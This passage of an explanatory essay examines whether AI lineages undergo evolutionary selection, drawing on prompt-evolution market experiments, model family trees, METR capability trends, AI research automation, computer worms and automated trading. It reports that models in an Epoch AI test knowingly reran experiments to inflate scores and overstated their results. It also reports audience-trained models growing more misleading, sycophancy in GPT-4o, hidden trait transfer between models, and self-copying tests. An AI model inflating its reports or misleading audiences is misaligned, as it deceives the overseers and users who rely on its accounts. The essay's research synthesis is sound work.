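These models are now old, but which models were tested matters less than the finding that the same selection rule can produce opposite results. It is also unclear how much selection contributed to those results. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, its population could become generous even if the survivors were chosen at random.

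Cooperation between AIs isn't necessarily good for people either. Vallinder and Hughes point out that companies' agents could cooperate to fix prices. All the agents in each group in their experiment used the same model, so the experiment can't show how generous agents would fare against a selfish newcomer built on a different model.

### Markets that selected prompts

Selection is easier to isolate when the agents don't know the rules and the experiment includes a comparison in which success makes no difference. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did both in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem that involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

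Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent ran out of money, the experimenters replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

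The agents had no memory and received no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents therefore could not plan to exploit the rules.

In the comparison condition there was no money at all. Two agents disappeared at random each round, and any agent could be the parent of a replacement. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but success no longer affected which ones spread, so this condition meets two of Lewontin's conditions and not the third. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and found these averages:

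| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The rise from 38 to 67 percent without selection was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they made. Taken alone, a change that consistent would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, which researchers usually count as significant. But they made 12 such tests, and each additional test makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by luck. The corrected figure was about 12 percent. The rise may still not have been due to chance, since the model may tend to write prompts that ask for more careful work, but ten runs were too few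 to tell.

In the market with fines for wrong answers, accuracy rose by 57 points, but it also rose by 29 points in the comparison without selection, so selection may account for only about half of the gain. In the market where tokens cost money, selection counteracted this apparent drift and left accuracy 57 points below the comparison. Both final differences in accuracy were significant, but the extra token use in the market with fines was not.

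### Why accuracy fell when nobody paid for it

The collapse in accuracy is the most important result, because nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that worked through a sum step by step wrote more and were right more often. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82 (1 would be perfect), and it was almost as strong without selection. Charging for length therefore removed the prompts that produced correct answers. By the end, prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

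Price's equation, which Yudkowsky used earlier, shows how this works. Suppose half the agents write out their working and are right 70 percent of the time, while the other half just guess and are right 10 percent of the time. Average accuracy is 40 percent. If the charge means that the careful agents leave 0.8 copies each and the guessers 1.2, then

change in average accuracy = (0.8 × 0.7 + 1.2 × 0.1)/2 − 0.4 = −0.06

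Accuracy falls to 34 percent in one generation, although it doesn't directly affect which agents are copied. A trait can disappear simply because it accompanies something that costs money.

Selection also reduced the number of lineages. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. This never happened without selection, even though about two agents per round disappeared in both conditions. Like a shaken vial, this market offered only one way to do well, and one lineage took over. More lineages survived in the market with fines, but it also replaced fewer than half as many agents, so the two markets aren't directly comparable on this point.

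All this took only about 50 replacements in a population of 20, because the model could already do sums carefully or guess. The market determined only which prompts survived.

Real customers would often notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The results give a rough idea of how large a penalty would be enough to favor careful agents. If agents paid a fine F for each mistake as well as paying for tokens, the careful agents that evolved in one market would pay an average of 443 + 0.06F per answer, and the terse ones from the other would pay 160 + 0.90F. Careful work becomes cheaper once F exceeds about 337 units. But this assumes that someone checks every answer, and if customers caught only a tenth of the mistakes, the fine would have to be ten times as high.

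Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, and they didn't try a market that priced both traits. They chose the task because they knew that longer working tends to improve accuracy. Unexpected links between traits would be more worrying, because nobody would know what to fine.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) looked for such links involving honesty in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model played 20 different customers, voters or readers, who chose between two versions of each message.

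In one method, El and Zou trained the models to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. In the other, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Here are the results of the second method, with the share of messages that a separate model judged to be false or misleading:

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading before | Misleading after |
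|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of these six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. Populist rhetoric in elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased in both models.

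Percentages can make these changes look larger than they are. Qwen's misleading posts increased by 189 percent, but they were so rare to begin with that this meant about three more in every hundred. El and Zou's summary also pairs some results that don't belong together. It puts Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3 percent increase in disinformation under the other training method.

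Success did not always require dishonesty, either. Llama won more readers on social media while misleading them less. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better, which suggests that some of the change came from the training itself. Training a version on randomly chosen messages would help to settle this, like Pilgrim and colleagues' comparison without selection.

El and Zou checked one result with people. Given 925 pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56 percent of the time, about as often as the simulated customers did. So what a model learns from simulated customers can also work on real people, at least in sales.

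This is also the only one of these experiments in which anyone besides the experimenters took part, and those people were customers. No experiment here had AI systems and people competing for a resource that both needed. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents didn't even take money from one another, since each earned its 100 units regardless of how the others did. None of these experiments measured how much the needs of people and machines overlap.

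## Evidence from AI systems in use

Unlike the agents in those experiments, AI systems on the market compete with people for some things, including work and electricity. Many also have a recorded ancestry, so researchers can check what passes from one system to the next.

### Family trees of models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, many of which are adapted from earlier ones. A developer may train a model further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The new model's page can list the original as its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed the 1.86 million models then on the site and used these records to draw family trees.

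One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, but only two of those had children of their own. Some other trees reach almost 40 generations.

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and purpose. Models from the same family had much more similar labels than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes three at random, each child keeps seven, but on average only about five stay unchanged in both children. If fine-tuning instead changes the same three traits in the same way, the children match each other on all ten.

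Some of this resemblance may come from the labelling. Hugging Face tags a fine-tuned model with its parent's name, so siblings can share a tag that the parent lacks. The labels also leave out the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

The changes from parent to child models went in consistent directions. About 15 percent of child models had a different licence from their parent, usually a less restrictive one, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages often had children that listed only English, and the children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

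Laufer and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the market and developers' habits explain these trends, but this isn't yet evidence of selection. If every model had exactly one child, and 15 percent of the children of restrictively licensed models switched to an open licence, restrictive licences would gradually disappear even though no model left more descendants than any other. Showing selection would require checking whether openly licensed models have more children than restrictively licensed ones, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition between families to future work.

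Models can also inherit traits that nobody chose to pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. The effect generally appeared only if both had started as the same model. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) list this among the ways an unsafe tendency could reach later systems. They warn that the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove inheritance, because each could have acquired it separately.

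### How long a model lasts

Commercial AI models are available for only a short time. According to Anthropic's retirement schedule, its Claude 3 Opus model was available to developers for 22 months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 16 months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 12 months, until February 2026.

Models lose their lead sooner than that. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). Google and Meta both released new leading models in a single week in October, according to thezvi's *AI #190*. New versions therefore appear at least as often as Lo and Zhao assumed when they set an AI generation at three months to a year.

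A developer that has kept a retired model's weights can bring it back, much as Lenski's group can revive frozen bacteria, so the model is not fully extinct even if no copies are running. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company existed.

### Who does the selecting

Developers make most of the decisions about AI development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, although developers now use AI systems to help develop new ones.

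Customers influence these decisions by what they pay for, and sometimes by objecting when a model is removed. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared its removal to losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and also made GPT-5 friendlier. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

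Users' attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months and changed its successor. This didn't require GPT-4o to want to survive. Users and OpenAI also wanted different things, at least in part, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering people too much. As Hendrycks and Drexler feared, a manner that people enjoy can help keep a model in use whether or not that manner is good for them.

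### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons would grow a little over threefold in a year at the earlier rate and about tenfold at the new rate. Publicly available models have reached 27 hours on the hardest tasks with checkable answers.

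The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of human time had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

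Progress is slower where success is hard to check. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

Everyday work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he allowed for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. Estimates based on METR's tests were more than 30 times longer, partly because an expert who knows a project can finish a task much faster than the skilled outsiders METR timed.

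### How much of AI research AI can do

In November 2026, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

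People still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers responsible for the main stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said that his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Yet in an internal poll, which Infobae also describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest model than a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, but farmers once made a similar comparison between tractors and horses.

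More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster science. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better training method and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The testers compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After the testers allowed for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

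Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which raises the chance of getting a high score by luck. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above average. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that rerunning the experiments would inflate their scores. A company that relied on such reports to decide how to train its next model would be selecting methods partly for how much their results were exaggerated.

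By the time Epoch AI published the results, newer models were available whose training data probably included the human method. They did better than the earlier models but still didn't match the human method. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with good ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

AI may still be speeding up its own development a good deal by assisting people. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's researchers reported in November 2026 that scores for Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup by October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their finding that AI contributed mainly by assisting staff, not by working alone.

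Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version because it considered the data commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. AI's contribution is probably substantial, but its size is uncertain.

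### Computer viruses

Computer viruses are an older kind of software that has long acted without close supervision. In a reply to a reader, Boudry calls viruses and worms (programs that spread across networks by themselves) a natural experiment that has run for decades. They have had billions of machines to infect but have not taken over the internet.

Computer worms failed despite spreading quickly. In January 2003, the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. In the competition equations, it had a very high growth rate but a small carrying capacity, because it could run only on machines with one particular flaw. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, so owners could shrink the worm's niche by installing it.

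In 2004, the Netsky computer worm displaced two other worms, MyDoom and Bagle, by deleting them from computers it infected. Its programmer had designed it to do this, so the contest was between the people who wrote the worms.

Boudry says that computer viruses constantly mutate, but most of this mutation disguises a virus without giving it new abilities. New abilities come from human programmers, as Farmer and Belin had observed by 1990. The history of these viruses therefore shows that fast copying alone doesn't lead to displacement, but it is much weaker evidence about AI programs that could find new flaws and rewrite themselves.

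One of Boudry's readers raised the more general obstacle that every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it for something else. A large AI model would need to steal time on many expensive processors, and their owners would be more likely to notice than the owner of an infected home computer. This protection would be weaker if an AI could earn money and rent processors openly.

Recent tests indicate that some AI models can copy themselves to other computers under favourable conditions.

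### Trading faster than people can react

Automated trading is a clearer case of machines taking over a niche. On stock exchanges that accept electronic orders, programs can profit from price differences that last thousandths of a second, too short a time for any human to act.

In 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. These events became much more common at durations below about a second, which is roughly the limit of how fast people can respond. Johnson and colleagues proposed that below this timescale the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to an ecology of machines alone, in which many programs crowd into the same few strategies and move prices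 together.

Later work cast doubt on that explanation. Tobias Braun and colleagues reported in 2018 that in at least 60 percent of the extreme events they examined, most of the price change came from a single order. A large order can have this effect without any feedback between competing programs. The events were real and too fast for people to react to, but many may not have come from an ecology of competing programs.

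In 2022, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill published a study of competition between trading firms in London. They used records of failed orders as well as successful ones to see which firms had lost races to make the same trade. For a typical large company's shares, these races happened about once a minute, and the winner was often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms won more than 80 percent of them.

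Faster programs replaced slower ones in this niche, and programs replaced many of the people who used to trade on exchange floors. But other people own the winning firms, keep the profits and can switch the programs off. Governments can also restrict the programs. After US share prices fell and largely recovered within about half an hour in May 2010, regulators introduced rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far. The pause gives people time to intervene, and because it applies to every trading firm, none gains an advantage by refusing it.

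### Whether AI lineages can maintain themselves

Some of the old argument's premises already hold. Technology has opened niches that software fills, such as subsecond trading and monitoring the training of other software. AI models vary, pass on traits, and differ greatly in how many descendants they have. Developers improve them within months.

Other premises hold only in part. AI competes with people for some kinds of work, but nothing suggests that it is yet taking enough land or energy from them to reduce their numbers. People sometimes restrict AI, as regulators did with trading programs, though rivalry between companies gives each of them a reason to keep developing it. There is also little direct evidence of selection that no human controls. Developers, buyers and users do nearly all the selecting, even if nobody plans the overall result.

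Independence is the premise that clearly fails, because no AI lineage can maintain itself without people. A program that copies itself still needs people to supply electricity, replace broken chips and make new ones. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories that depend on specialised machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

AI systems can't yet manage even the software side alone. According to Naam's figures, agents succeed at real tasks of several minutes 80 percent of the time. If keeping a lineage going required ten such tasks in a row, and nobody corrected the agent's mistakes, it would complete all ten only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). An agent that could notice and repair its own errors would do better, so this part of AI's dependence on humans could shrink quickly.

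AI systems will probably depend on people for hardware for longer. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to make major interventions only three times. But restarting a program is much easier than manufacturing a chip. To maintain their own hardware, AI systems would need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and no such robots exist. In Lo and Zhao's model, though, AIs could lose the incentive to help people long before they could maintain their own hardware.
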